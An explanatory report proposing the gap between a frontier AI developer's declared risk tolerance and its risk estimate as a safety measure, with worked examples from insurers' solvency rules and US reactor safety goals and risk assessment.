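# Headroom to a Stated Risk Tolerance as a Measure of Frontier AI Safety

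## What headroom to a risk tolerance means

Headroom to a risk tolerance is the gap between the most risk an organisation declares it will accept and the risk it estimates it is running. For example, a company that builds advanced AI could declare that it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of its systems causing a catastrophe, estimate the actual chance at 1 in 50,000, and publish the gap every quarter. The idea comes from insurance. An insurer's board approves a risk appetite statement, which sets out the amount and kinds of risk the firm will take to meet its aims, and managers track how close the firm is to its limits.

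Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's 2025 law, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computational operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* counts only about five to eight companies that meet the test, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

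What counts as a catastrophe is less settled. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, reports in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that Britain's National Risk Register uses the word only for events that kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) uses a biological incident that kills at least a million people as its worked example. The routes to harm are more widely agreed. The Forum lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks on critical systems, and AI systems that act against their makers' intentions.

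Developers already have reasons to assess these risks at intervals. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify (Mayer Brown, 2025). The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the AI evaluation organisation METR, has developers fully reassess their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. The result of an assessment might be "low" or "1 in 50,000", but a reader can't tell from this result alone whether the developer should carry on, add safeguards or stop. Comparing it with the previous quarter's result helps only a little, since a risk can fall and still be far too high. Aviation engineers work to a fixed limit, as the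 US Federal Aviation Administration allows fewer than one failure of the kind that prevents safe flight and landing per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents this figure as a model for AI.

### The terms

Headroom is the gap between a developer's risk tolerance and its risk estimate. A risk tolerance is the most risk an organisation declares it will accept, given as the probability that stated activities will cause harm of a stated severity within a stated period. The risk estimate is the developer's assessed probability of that same harm after accounting for its safeguards. Risk managers would call this residual risk, as opposed to inherent risk, which is the risk before any safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction to older safety-critical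 industries. A safety margin is the smallest headroom a developer requires before it treats a risk as acceptable, and it allows for error in the estimate and for change before the next estimate.

Developers currently rely mostly on capability thresholds rather than risk tolerances. A capability threshold describes a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it, such as the ability to automate a cyber attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. Capability is easier to test than risk, but it is only a proxy for it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability captures the possibility of harm but often neglects outside factors, such as how many people want to do the harm. Two models of equal ability can pose very different risks if one is open to the public and the other runs only inside the company.

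### What a tolerance has to fix

A risk tolerance must specify a severity as well as a probability. If a company announced only "we accept a risk of 1 in 10,000", nobody could check whether it had stayed within that limit, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of fifty deaths is a different commitment from the same chance of a million deaths.

In practice, developers more often leave out the probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, found none that expressed its tolerance as severity combined with probability, and gave almost all of them less than 10% of the available marks for defining a tolerance. For example, the framework of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, names a severity for misuse of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It gives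 no likelihood for that harm, so a risk estimate cannot be placed above or below the tolerance.

The period matters because small annual risks add up. A constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 1 in 1,000 over a decade, so a developer that didn't state the period could choose whichever interpretation made it look better.

A developer has to define the scope of its tolerance by specifying which activities count (training, internal use, public release, perhaps theft of the model) and whether the tolerance applies to each model or to everything the company runs. It also has to choose between absolute risk, which is the risk its systems pose whatever other developers do, and marginal risk, which is what they add to the risk from other available systems. The Frontier Model Forum reports that in mid-2025 Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools could not produce, while Anthropic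 started its assessments from a fixed 2023 baseline. If a developer measures marginal risk, its estimate can drop towards zero because a rival has released something equally dangerous, even though nobody is safer. The Forum uses the term "risk creep" for the cumulative effect, in which many small additions to risk, each acceptable by itself, compound into a large one.

Even a tolerance for absolute risk covers only one company. If eight developers each ran an independent annual risk of 1 in 50,000, the public would face a combined risk of about 1 in 6,250. That would exceed a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, even though each developer could report ample headroom against it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, makes the general point that society accepts risk from all the companies together, while most discussion considers them one at a time.

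Finally, the developer needs a rule for handling uncertainty, because an honest risk estimate is a range. Suppose the middle of the range is 1 in 50,000 and the upper end is 1 in 5,000. The developer is then within a 1 in 10,000 limit by the middle figure but over it by the upper one. Unless the developer has said beforehand which figure counts, it can choose after seeing the result. METR's template instead handles uncertainty through the safety margin, whose size depends on the level of uncertainty.

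Abaluck gives a similar list for forecasts. He wants each forecast to be as specific as a prediction-market contract, and his template specifies the condition (a named model goes on general release without enhanced biosecurity safeguards), the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the population, and the part the model must have played. This causal role is easy to forget, but a tolerance that counts harm "from" a model needs wording that excludes, for example, an attack by a terrorist who used a chatbot only to book a train.

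### Difference, ratio and orders of magnitude

Write T for the tolerance and R for the risk estimate, both as probabilities of the same harm over the same period. With T at 1 in 10,000 a year (0.0001) and R at 1 in 50,000 a year (0.00002), there are three ways to state the headroom:

- as a difference, T − R = 0.0001 − 0.00002 = 0.00008;
- as a ratio, T/R = 0.0001/0.00002 = 5;
- in orders of magnitude, log10(T/R) = log10(5), or about 0.7, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

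When the estimate equals T, the difference is 0, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. The table keeps T at 1 in 10,000 and varies the estimate.

| Risk estimate (R) | Difference (T − R) | Ratio (T/R) | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000,000 | 0.0000998 | 500 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.00008 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.00005 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 5,000 | −0.0001 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

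The top two rows show why ratios suit rare events. If a developer cut its risk a hundredfold, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000,000, the ratio would rise from 5 to 500, but the difference would grow by only a quarter because it can never exceed T.

Ratios also suit the way analysts build the estimates, which is by multiplying factors together. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from one kind of attack as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. For an attack in stages, the chance of success is the product of the conditional probabilities for each stage. If one factor is three times too low, the whole estimate is three times too low, whatever the other factors are. The size of such an error can therefore be compared directly with the headroom ratio. With headroom of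 5, the true risk would still be under the limit if the estimate were three times too low, but not if it were ten times too low. A developer that fears tenfold errors should therefore set its safety margin at a ratio of 10 or more. With R at 1 in 50,000, it would then fail its own test while still under its limit.

The difference still has one use, which is to show how much more risk a developer can take on. This works because the probability that at least one of several separate rare events happens is very nearly the sum of their probabilities. A developer with 0.00008 left could launch four more systems with a risk of 0.00002 each before reaching the limit. Caputo and colleagues suggest this sort of accounting in the form of risk budgets, which a manager would divide between development and deployment.

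Very large ratios are suspect. An estimate of 1 in 10 billion would give this developer a ratio of a million, but it is more likely that the risk model omits a route to harm than that the risk is really that low.

### The case for making it the core measure

Tracking headroom over time helps a developer decide when to act, because it shows how fast the developer is approaching its risk limit. Suppose the developer in the example starts with a ratio of 5 and its risk doubles every six months as its models improve. It loses 0.3 orders of magnitude of headroom every six months and reaches its limit in about 14 months. If it has set a safety margin of 2, it crosses the margin after about eight months, which leaves six months to strengthen safeguards or hold back a release. A capability threshold gives less notice, since a model has either reached it or not. Abaluck makes a stronger objection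 to relying on demonstrated capabilities, because they may show up only after a dangerous change in some ability that nobody was measuring. Campos and colleagues warn that without a defined tolerance, risk may gradually increase and safeguards become less and less adequate without anyone crossing a line.

The measure also makes explicit a value judgment about how much risk of mass death is acceptable. A developer makes this judgment whenever it decides that its safeguards are good enough to release a model. Campos and colleagues call this an implicit tolerance, which most outsiders cannot see. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) likewise found that developers' frameworks often leave implicit both their definition of risk and their reasons for choosing particular thresholds. Publishing T lets readers separate disagreements about facts from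 disagreements about values. For example, two developers might both estimate a risk of 1 in 50,000, but one might set its tolerance at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 100,000. Their ratios would be 5 and 0.5, and the difference would come entirely from how much risk each is willing to impose on other people.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long pessimistic about advanced AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a framework should estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. Headroom doesn't reflect benefits unless whoever sets T has already weighed them. Caputo and colleagues also favour considering benefits, but think they are still too hard to estimate for a useful comparison. If they are right, a fixed limit is more workable for now.

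There are two reasons to doubt headroom as a measure of safety. First, the risk estimate may be too uncertain to subtract from the limit. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on what the state of the art in modelling AI risk is. Second, the developer sets the limit, so it can give itself headroom by choosing a generous one.

### Where the proposal stands

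No published proposal appears to use headroom as the main measure of a frontier developer's safety. The scheme is an inference that combines parts of different works.

Abaluck's proposal, the closest to a headroom report, is a dashboard that tracks over time the probabilities of catastrophe within one to twelve months. A tripwire would bring in the regulator, most naturally to pause further frontier development until the forecasts fall. Unlike in a headroom report, outside evaluators would make the forecasts, because Abaluck thinks the companies have too little incentive to reduce the risk. These evaluators would be AI models with read-only access to each developer's code and research notes. The dashboard also differs in showing the probabilities without their distance from a limit. Abaluck leaves the limit to separate analysis, saying only that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would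 demand immediate action.

The concept of tolerance comes from Campos and colleagues, who define it as probability times severity per unit of time or, where that isn't possible, as a cap on the probability of a described scenario. They think regulators should set it. The safety margin and regular reassessment come from METR's template.

Anterola and colleagues come closest to calculating how far a model is from a risk tolerance. They estimate the expected harm from a model that can complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, and compare it with a benchmark of $1 billion a year. On their central inputs, access would have to fall to about 1.5% of what public release allows before the added harm dropped below the benchmark. Public release therefore has a headroom ratio of about 0.015, or −1.8 orders of magnitude. They present their inputs as illustrative and warn that the $1 billion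 in SB 53 refers to a single incident, whereas their figure is the total for a year. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a number.

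## Insurers' risk appetite statements

The solvency coverage ratio, which insurers already publish, works much like headroom. *From insight to action* (2025), the consultancy LCP's yearly review of 100 large non-life insurers in the UK and Ireland, defines it as eligible own funds divided by the solvency capital requirement (SCR). An insurer's own funds are roughly what it would have left after paying everything it owes. The SCR is the capital it must hold to survive a year's losses with 99.5% probability. An insurer with 150% coverage therefore holds half as much again as the SCR.

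Most insurers keep their coverage well above 100%. Even the 20 with the lowest coverage in LCP's sample averaged 141% at the end of 2024. *Target Solvency Ratio and Risk Appetite*, a chapter on insurers' internal capital targets, explains that an insurer holding only the minimum would have to raise new capital after any loss, which no firm can keep doing. The board decides how far above the minimum to stay and records that decision in the risk appetite statement.

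### What the board writes down

In SS4/18, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, describes what the statement should contain. The PRA (2018) expects the board to approve the statement and to explain why it expressed the appetite in those terms and how it settled on the level. A board that accepts a 1 in 10 chance of some outcome should therefore be able to explain why it did not choose 1 in 20. When the PRA consulted on a draft, *Financial management and planning by insurers* (2017), it thought that most insurers were already doing what the draft described.

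The statement should cover every material risk and set limits for each type. The types include market risk (investments losing value), underwriting risk (claims costing more than expected), operational risk and liquidity risk. Without separate limits, an insurer could stay within its total limit while taking on too much of one kind of risk. Many of the limits are numbers, but the PRA accepts written descriptions for risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), the global standard-setter, lists typical wordings in its *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026). One caps the loss from a single catastrophe at a sum of money, and another states that the insurer has no appetite for internal fraud.

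The board also has to state how much capital it wants to keep in reasonably foreseeable market conditions. The PRA gives the example of holding enough capital that there is "no more than a 1 in X probability" of SCR coverage falling below 100%, as judged by stress tests or another suitable method. The PRA asks the board to consider, among other things, errors in the insurer's monitoring figures, the sudden jumps that a combination of bad events can cause, how the insurer's failure would affect policyholders, and whether its rescue options would be available when it needed them.

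One respondent to the PRA's consultation complained that a passage in the proposals could amount to an official demand for a buffer above the SCR. The PRA replied in its policy statement *Financial management and planning by insurers* (2018) that boards are responsible for deciding how much capital to keep. An insurer therefore has a legal minimum it cannot change and a stricter limit it sets itself. It also has little freedom in how it calculates the minimum. In LCP's sample, 74 of the 100 firms used the regulators' standard formula for the SCR, and the other 26 used full or partial internal models, which need a regulator's approval.

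### A worked example

Suppose an insurer has own funds of £180 million and an SCR of £120 million, which gives coverage of 180/120 = 150%. Its board will accept no more than a 1 in 10 chance that coverage falls below 100% within a year. Suppose also that yearly changes in coverage are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

In a normal distribution, one year in ten falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average, which here is 1.28 × 25 = 32 points. To stay at or above 100% after a fall of that size, the insurer must start the year with at least 132%. It has 150%, so its headroom is 18 points to the appetite and 50 points to the SCR. The appetite requires £158.4 million, which leaves £21.6 million of headroom.

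The same result can be expressed as a ratio of probabilities, the form that suits AI risk. A fall of 50 points is two standard deviations, which happens in about one year in 44. The board tolerates one year in 10, so the headroom ratio is about 4.4.

Boards can accept a 1 in 10 chance of breaching the SCR because the SCR is itself a buffer. An insurer whose coverage had just fallen to 100% would still hold £120 million, enough to survive all but the worst year in 200.

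The example is sensitive to the standard deviation. By definition, a loss equal to the whole SCR, or 100 points of coverage, should have a probability of 1 in 200. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a fall of 100 points is four standard deviations, which has a probability of only about 1 in 30,000 under a normal distribution. Either large losses are much more common than a normal distribution implies, or 25 points is too low. A normal distribution matches the 1 in 200 probability only if the standard deviation is about 39 points. The table shows the coverage the insurer would need under each assumption, with its headroom from 150% in brackets.

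| Board's appetite for a breach | Coverage needed, standard deviation of 25 points | Coverage needed, standard deviation of 39 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 132% (18) | 150% (0) |
| 1 in 20 | 141% (9) | 164% (−14) |
| 1 in 50 | 151% (−1) | 180% (−30) |
| 1 in 200 | 164% (−14) | 200% (−50) |

With the larger standard deviation, the insurer has no headroom, although its capital, its SCR and its board's appetite haven't changed. The 50-point distance to the SCR doesn't depend on the assumed standard deviation, which is a good reason to report both distances.

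### When headroom shrinks

The PRA expects managers and the board to receive regular figures that compare performance with the business plan and show whether any deviation is within the risk appetite. An insurer whose capital surplus moves quickly should produce these figures more often. The figures can be approximate, as long as they reflect the main causes of change well enough to be useful.

Suppose storm claims reduce the insurer's own funds from £180 million to £156 million. Coverage falls to 130%, which is 2 points below the appetite but still 30 points above the SCR. The PRA expects the insurer to limit its exposure to the risks concerned and revise its business plan to fit the appetite again. To bring coverage back to 132%, the insurer could buy reinsurance or sell volatile investments until the SCR fell to about £118 million, or it could raise £2.4 million of new capital. The PRA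 changed "timely" action in the draft of SS4/18 to "appropriately timed" action in the final text because a respondent pointed out that some deviations call for a slower response.

Insurers also plan such measures in advance. The PRA wants the plans to be realistic and approved by the board. It asks insurers to check whether the plans depend on other firms or on market conditions. A plan to buy reinsurance after a disaster is little use if every other insurer wants reinsurance at the same time. Some measures may be worth taking before trouble starts.

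A trigger point is the level at which an insurer intends to carry out a planned measure. One respondent to the consultation objected to triggers that would force insurers to act before assessing the situation, and the PRA largely agreed. It kept the expectation of trigger points only where an insurer already counts a future measure's benefit when calculating its SCR or its reserves for claims. If an insurer reports a lower requirement today because it promises to cut its exposure in a crisis, the PRA wants some certainty about when it would do so.

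Dividends reduce headroom, just as losses do. From the original £180 million, a dividend of £20 million would leave coverage at 133%, just inside the appetite, and a dividend of £25 million would leave it at 129%, outside it. The PRA does not normally expect an insurer to seek approval for a dividend if its coverage is above 100% and it is within its appetite and likely to remain so after paying. But the PRA expects advance notice if the insurer is already close to its appetite or the dividend would bring it close. It would presumably expect notice of the £20 million dividend, though SS4/18 contains no figure for "close". One respondent told the PRA that some insurers had seen little change in practice since it stopped giving formal clearance for dividends.

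### The ORSA and the business plan

Insurers use the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) to connect their coverage ratio, which describes a single day, to a business plan that runs for several years. In the ORSA, they regularly assess their own risks and the capital they need to bear them. The IAIS says the ORSA extends further into the future than the period regulators use to set required capital. In Britain, the PRA expects the ORSA to link an insurer's business plan, risk appetite and capital management plans.

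Suppose the insurer in the example plans to sell more policies, so that its SCR grows by 10% a year while profits add £8 million a year to its own funds. Coverage would fall from 150% to 142% after one year, 135% after two and 128% after three, falling below its 132% limit in the third year even without a bad year for claims. The board can see this before it approves the plan, and can slow the growth or arrange more capital. Coverage at CNP, an insurer in LCP's sample, similarly fell from 155% to 117% in 2024 because CNP expected to write more business, which raised its SCR.

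The ORSA also tests whether the target is high enough. The IAIS gives two invented insurers as illustrations. The first, a life insurer, has coverage of 145% against a target of 160%, and an interest rate shock would take it down to 120%. The second sells motor and property insurance and has coverage of 180% against a target of 150%, but a shock to claims would take it down to 90%. Judged by headroom to target, the property insurer looks much safer, with 30 points to spare while the life insurer is 15 points short. Yet only the property insurer would breach 100% in its stress test. Its target is too low for the risks it runs. To survive a 90-point fall it would need about 190%, and against that figure it is 10 points short. (The IAIS gives no probabilities for the two shocks, so the comparison is rough.)

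Several people check an ORSA before a supervisor relies on it. In the IAIS's example of good practice, the head of the actuarial function validates the results independently, a risk committee challenges them, the board approves the capital targets, and internal auditors give an opinion on the process. American insurers above a certain size must carry out an ORSA at least once a year. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, explains the rules in a guidance manual. According to the NAIC (2025), the chief risk officer or an equivalent executive signs the summary report, which from the second year should list and explain material changes since the previous one. The IAIS adds that a supervisor can require the report with tracked changes.

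The American summary report is confidential by law because it contains commercial plans and forecasts, so the public learns an insurer's coverage but not the assessment behind it. The IAIS also warns that insurers will share such forecasts candidly with their supervisor only if they trust it not to punish them for doing so.

### A published range

L&G, a large British life insurer and asset manager, reported coverage of 201% in its half-year results on 5 August 2026. Its operating target range is 160–190% (L&G, 2026), so coverage was 11 points above the top of the range, 41 points above the bottom and 101 points above the SCR. These figures don't measure how likely L&G is to breach the SCR, which also depends on how much its coverage moves from year to year.

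A range has a top as well as a bottom because shareholders could put any capital the insurer doesn't need to other uses. L&G was partway through buying back £1.2 billion of its own shares and was raising its dividend. The French reinsurer SCOR (2026) calls its range of 185–220% "optimal", and it ended 2025 at 215%.

Published coverage can also fall steeply without any bad luck, so a change in headroom means little until the firm explains its cause. Aviva (2025) reported a drop from 206% to 177% in one quarter after it bought a rival, Direct Line. It had told investors to expect this. In the first quarter of 2026 its coverage fell from 180% to 171%. Aviva's *Q1 2026 Trading Update* (2026) attributes 15 points of deductions to a dividend, a share buyback and the expiry of a rule that had let some of its debt count as capital. Without them, coverage would have risen by 6 points. Across the industry,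 UK insurers' combined coverage fell from 200% to 194% in 2025. LCP's *Solvency II report* (2026) found that insurers mostly attributed this to acquisitions, growth, dividends and buybacks rather than to worse claims or higher risk.

### Rules against moving the appetite

An insurer that stays within its appetite can usually pay dividends without asking the PRA, so its board has a motive to loosen the appetite when headroom runs short. In the example, a £25 million dividend would leave the insurer with 129% coverage, below the 132% it needs under its 1 in 10 appetite. If the board changed the appetite to 1 in 8, the coverage needed would fall to just under 129%, and the dividend would be acceptable even though the insurer would be no safer.

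In paragraph 2.2 of SS4/18, the PRA expects an insurer's risk appetite statement to identify in advance the reasonably foreseeable circumstances in which the board might review and change it, and expects the board to sign off any revision. Under paragraph 2.7, only the board should make a significant change, and only after discussing the insurer's risks and capital needs as a whole. The same paragraph rules out a change made "solely to justify, or regularise, particular actions", such as taking on a new risk, changing investment policy or paying a dividend. The 2017 draft did not include the word "regularise", which extends the rule to a board that has already acted outside its appetite and wants to change the statement to fit.

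Under paragraph 4.5, the PRA may consider whether the way an insurer sets its appetite for capital is at fault if the insurer often changes that appetite, or if its capital is regularly or persistently outside it.

The PRA left room for insurers to change their risk appetite. Several respondents argued that a statement has to be stable enough for boards to rely on and flexible enough to stay relevant. The PRA added wording to recognise that insurers normally review their appetite every year or after a major external event, such as a financial crisis, which may well make existing limits wrong.

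These rules leave a lot to the supervisor's judgement. A board can nearly always find a second reason for a change, so it can deny that it acted "solely" to permit a dividend. SS4/18 also does not define "frequent". If the rules work, it is because the PRA supervises the firm continuously and can compare the dates of changes with those of dividends and acquisitions.

They also don't cover changes to the estimate. If the insurer in the example revised its standard deviation from 25 points to 22, the coverage it needed would fall to 128%, and it could pay the £25 million dividend without changing its 1 in 10 appetite. The ORSA protects against this through independent validation and the explanation of material changes.

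### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer could adopt the rules on changing the limit almost word for word. It could state in advance what would lead it to review its risk tolerance, leave any change to its board, and promise not to raise the tolerance just to permit a release. The practice of notifying a supervisor would be harder to adopt, because it requires a supervisor with the authority to object and enough knowledge of the firm to understand why the limit changed.

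The rule on trigger points would also be useful. A developer's risk estimate may rely partly on safeguards it has only promised, such as a plan to restrict access if it detects misuse. By the PRA's reasoning, the developer should count such a plan in its estimate only if it has fixed the point at which it would act.

A developer could set its safety margin the way an insurer does. Suppose its risk estimate typically doubles or halves between reports, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. To keep the chance that the next estimate exceeds its tolerance to 1 in 10, the developer would need headroom of 1.28 × 0.3 = 0.38 orders of magnitude, or a ratio of about 2.4. This allows for changes in the estimate but not for an error that every estimate shares. An insurer would eventually discover such an error when claims came in higher than its model predicted. A developer might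 see no catastrophe for years and learn very little from that, because a decade without one is likely whether the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

The largest difference between an insurer and an AI developer is that the insurer compares its modelled losses with money it holds, which can still pay claims if the model is somewhat wrong. The developer has no reserve that could undo a pandemic. An insurer short of headroom can also raise capital instead of reducing its risk, whereas a developer can only reduce its risk, unless it raises its tolerance.

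## Reactor safety goals and Space Shuttle risk estimates

Like an AI developer, the operator of a nuclear reactor can't rely on a reserve, so it has to show by analysis that a disaster is unlikely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, published numerical safety goals in 1986 and uses a benchmark derived from them to judge changes to plants. NASA also relied on an estimate that disaster was unlikely when it flew the Space Shuttle, but its managers' figure was too low by a factor of roughly 10,000.

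### The reactor safety goals

The NRC's goals go back to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted. They grew out of recommendations by a presidential commission on the accident, according to *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001). The goals define an acceptable risk from a reactor as 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. One goal covers deaths soon after an accident, and another covers later deaths from cancer. Under the first goal, if people had a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of dying in other kinds of accidents, a reactor could add at most 1 in 2 million.

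The policy statement is not a regulation, but in 1990 the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC, 1998).

Deaths are hard to predict because they depend on the weather, the evacuation and where people live. The NRC therefore uses two simpler measures. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) that badly damage the reactor's fuel. Its benchmark is one per 10,000 reactor-years. Large early release frequency includes only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can get away, and its benchmark is one per 100,000 reactor-years.

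The first benchmark specifies everything a risk tolerance needs, but it doesn't cap the total risk from all reactors, just as a limit on a single AI company doesn't cap the total risk from all companies. A country with 100 reactors exactly at the benchmark should expect one core-damage accident a century. A yearly average can also hide short periods of high risk. The NRC's 1998 paper raised the possibility of a separate goal for temporary conditions, such as maintenance with the coolant partly drained.

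### How analysts build the estimate

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the smaller failures that could lead to it. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, a NASA training workshop (Boyer, 2017), traces the method's fault trees to work by Boeing and Bell Labs on launch systems for nuclear weapons around 1960. The nuclear industry adopted PRA in the 1970s, and all commercial American plants now use it.

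An analyst starts with an initiating event and draws an event tree, which branches wherever something can go right or wrong. In Boyer's example, a spacecraft leaks hydrazine, a toxic fuel. The tree branches on whether the spacecraft's systems detect the leak, whether they isolate it, and whether the fuel damages the flight electronics. Each path ends in an outcome, such as the loss of the spacecraft. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path, as in the calculation for an attack in stages, and adds the results for all the paths that end in that loss.

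The probabilities at the branches come from fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its causes. The leak goes undetected if the controller fails or if both pressure sensors fail. The controller also closes the isolation valves, so its failure can prevent both detection and isolation. An analyst who treated those two steps as independent would underestimate the risk.

Backup equipment causes a similar problem. Boyer considers a system with two valves that needs only one to work, where each valve fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the valves fail independently, both fail once in a million attempts. But a design flaw or a maintenance error can disable both at once. Boyer puts the chance of such a shared failure at 4.7% of one valve's failure rate, or 0.047 × 0.001 = 0.000047. Adding this to the one-in-a-million chance of independent failures gives 0.000048, which is 48 times the estimate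 that assumes independence.

Suppose a reactor needs these valves once every ten years and suffers core damage whenever both fail. Without shared failures, its core damage frequency from this cause is 1 in 10 million a year, which gives a headroom ratio of 1,000 against the benchmark. With shared failures, the frequency is about 1 in 210,000 a year and the ratio is 21. A third valve would help much less than a calculation that assumes independence suggests. That calculation puts the chance of all three failing at one in a billion, but a more detailed method in Boyer's example puts it at 26 in a million, still about half the figure for two valves. An AI developer that uses several safeguards on a model faces the same problem if one trick gets past all of them.

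### Which changes may add risk

Plant operators often want to change something the NRC has approved, for example to test certain valves less often. Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets out how they can use PRA to justify such a change. The latest version appears to be Revision 3, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). It still relies on the 1986 goals, although NRC staff proposed modifying them in 2001. The table gives its rules for core damage frequency. The rules for large early releases are the same, except that every number is ten times smaller.

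| Effect of the change on core damage frequency, per reactor-year | NRC's approach |
|---|---|
| Decrease | Meets the guideline |
| Increase below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it without requiring the plant's total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Increase above 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

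Suppose a plant has an estimated core damage frequency of 1 in 50,000, or 0.00002, which gives a headroom ratio of 5. Its operator proposes a change that would add 0.000005. The new total would be 0.000025, or 1 in 40,000, so the NRC would consider the change. A plant already at 0.000098 could not justify the same change, because its total would be 0.000103, above the benchmark of 0.0001.

The first plant has 0.00008 of headroom, but its operator can't use it all at once. The NRC would not normally consider even a single change that added 0.00002, although the plant would remain well below the benchmark. The guide also covers tracking cumulative changes, which matters because a series of small increases could otherwise use up the headroom unnoticed.

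The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory let operators drop every measure not required for "adequate protection", the minimum it must ensure whatever the cost. It chose a stricter policy because estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. The benchmark therefore already includes a margin above the minimum, much as an insurer's board keeps more capital than the law requires.

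Headroom also determines how much analysis an operator must do. If the estimate is far below the guideline, a simple worst-case calculation may be enough. If the estimate is closer to the guideline, the NRC expects more detail and reviews the application more intensively.

The NRC doesn't approve a change on the basis of a low risk estimate alone. The change must also comply with existing regulations, preserve several layers of protection and keep adequate engineering margins, and the operator must monitor its effects. The NRC calls the lines between its categories "intentionally blurry", which leaves room for judgement in both directions. It is stricter about changes that operators approve themselves. If the estimate exceeds the guideline, the operator can't approve the change on its own justification and must bring the case to the NRC. AI developers that approve their own releases have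 a similar conflict of interest, so a firm limit would suit them better than one that leaves room for judgement.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 doesn't cover changes that need no prior approval, but the NRC has since added guidance on them. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* reports that Regulatory Guide 1.261, effective from June 2026, endorses an industry method as an alternative way to evaluate these changes.

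### Which number counts when the estimate is a range

The NRC compares the mean of the estimate's probability distribution with the benchmark. This choice matters because distributions for rare events usually have a long tail of high values, which pulls the mean above the median.

The earlier example had a middle estimate of 1 in 50,000 and an upper end of 1 in 5,000. If there is a 5% chance that the true figure is above the upper end, and the distribution is lognormal, a shape PRA analysts often use, the mean is about 1 in 19,000. A plant with this estimate would still be below the benchmark under the NRC's rule, but its headroom ratio would be 1.9 rather than the 5 that the middle estimate implies.

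The mean reflects only the uncertainty that analysts have put into the model. The NRC distinguishes three kinds:

- Parameter uncertainty concerns the inputs, such as how often a pump fails. Analysts give each input a range and calculate the effect on the result.
- Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something, such as the behaviour of operators in an emergency. The NRC expects operators to try reasonable alternative assumptions and show that the change would generally still meet the guidelines.
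- Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the analysis leaves out. Some omissions, such as a type of external hazard, can be filled with more work. For others no method exists, and the NRC gives the influence of an organisation's performance on safety as an example.

The NRC considers the treatment of parameter uncertainty fairly mature, but it describes the size of an omitted risk as difficult, if not impossible, to determine. A narrow range around an estimate is therefore no evidence that the estimate includes everything important. When an analysis omits a risk, the operator can widen the analysis, accept a stricter guideline or argue that the omission doesn't affect the decision.

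### The reactor accident record

The accident record provides a rough check on the estimates. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, counted three core-melt accidents at commercial reactors worldwide: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is three in about 15,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 5,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full modern PRA, had predicted 1 in 20,000 for American reactors in the 1970s. Against the later benchmark of 1 in 10,000, the headroom ratio is 2 using the prediction and 0.5 using the accident record.

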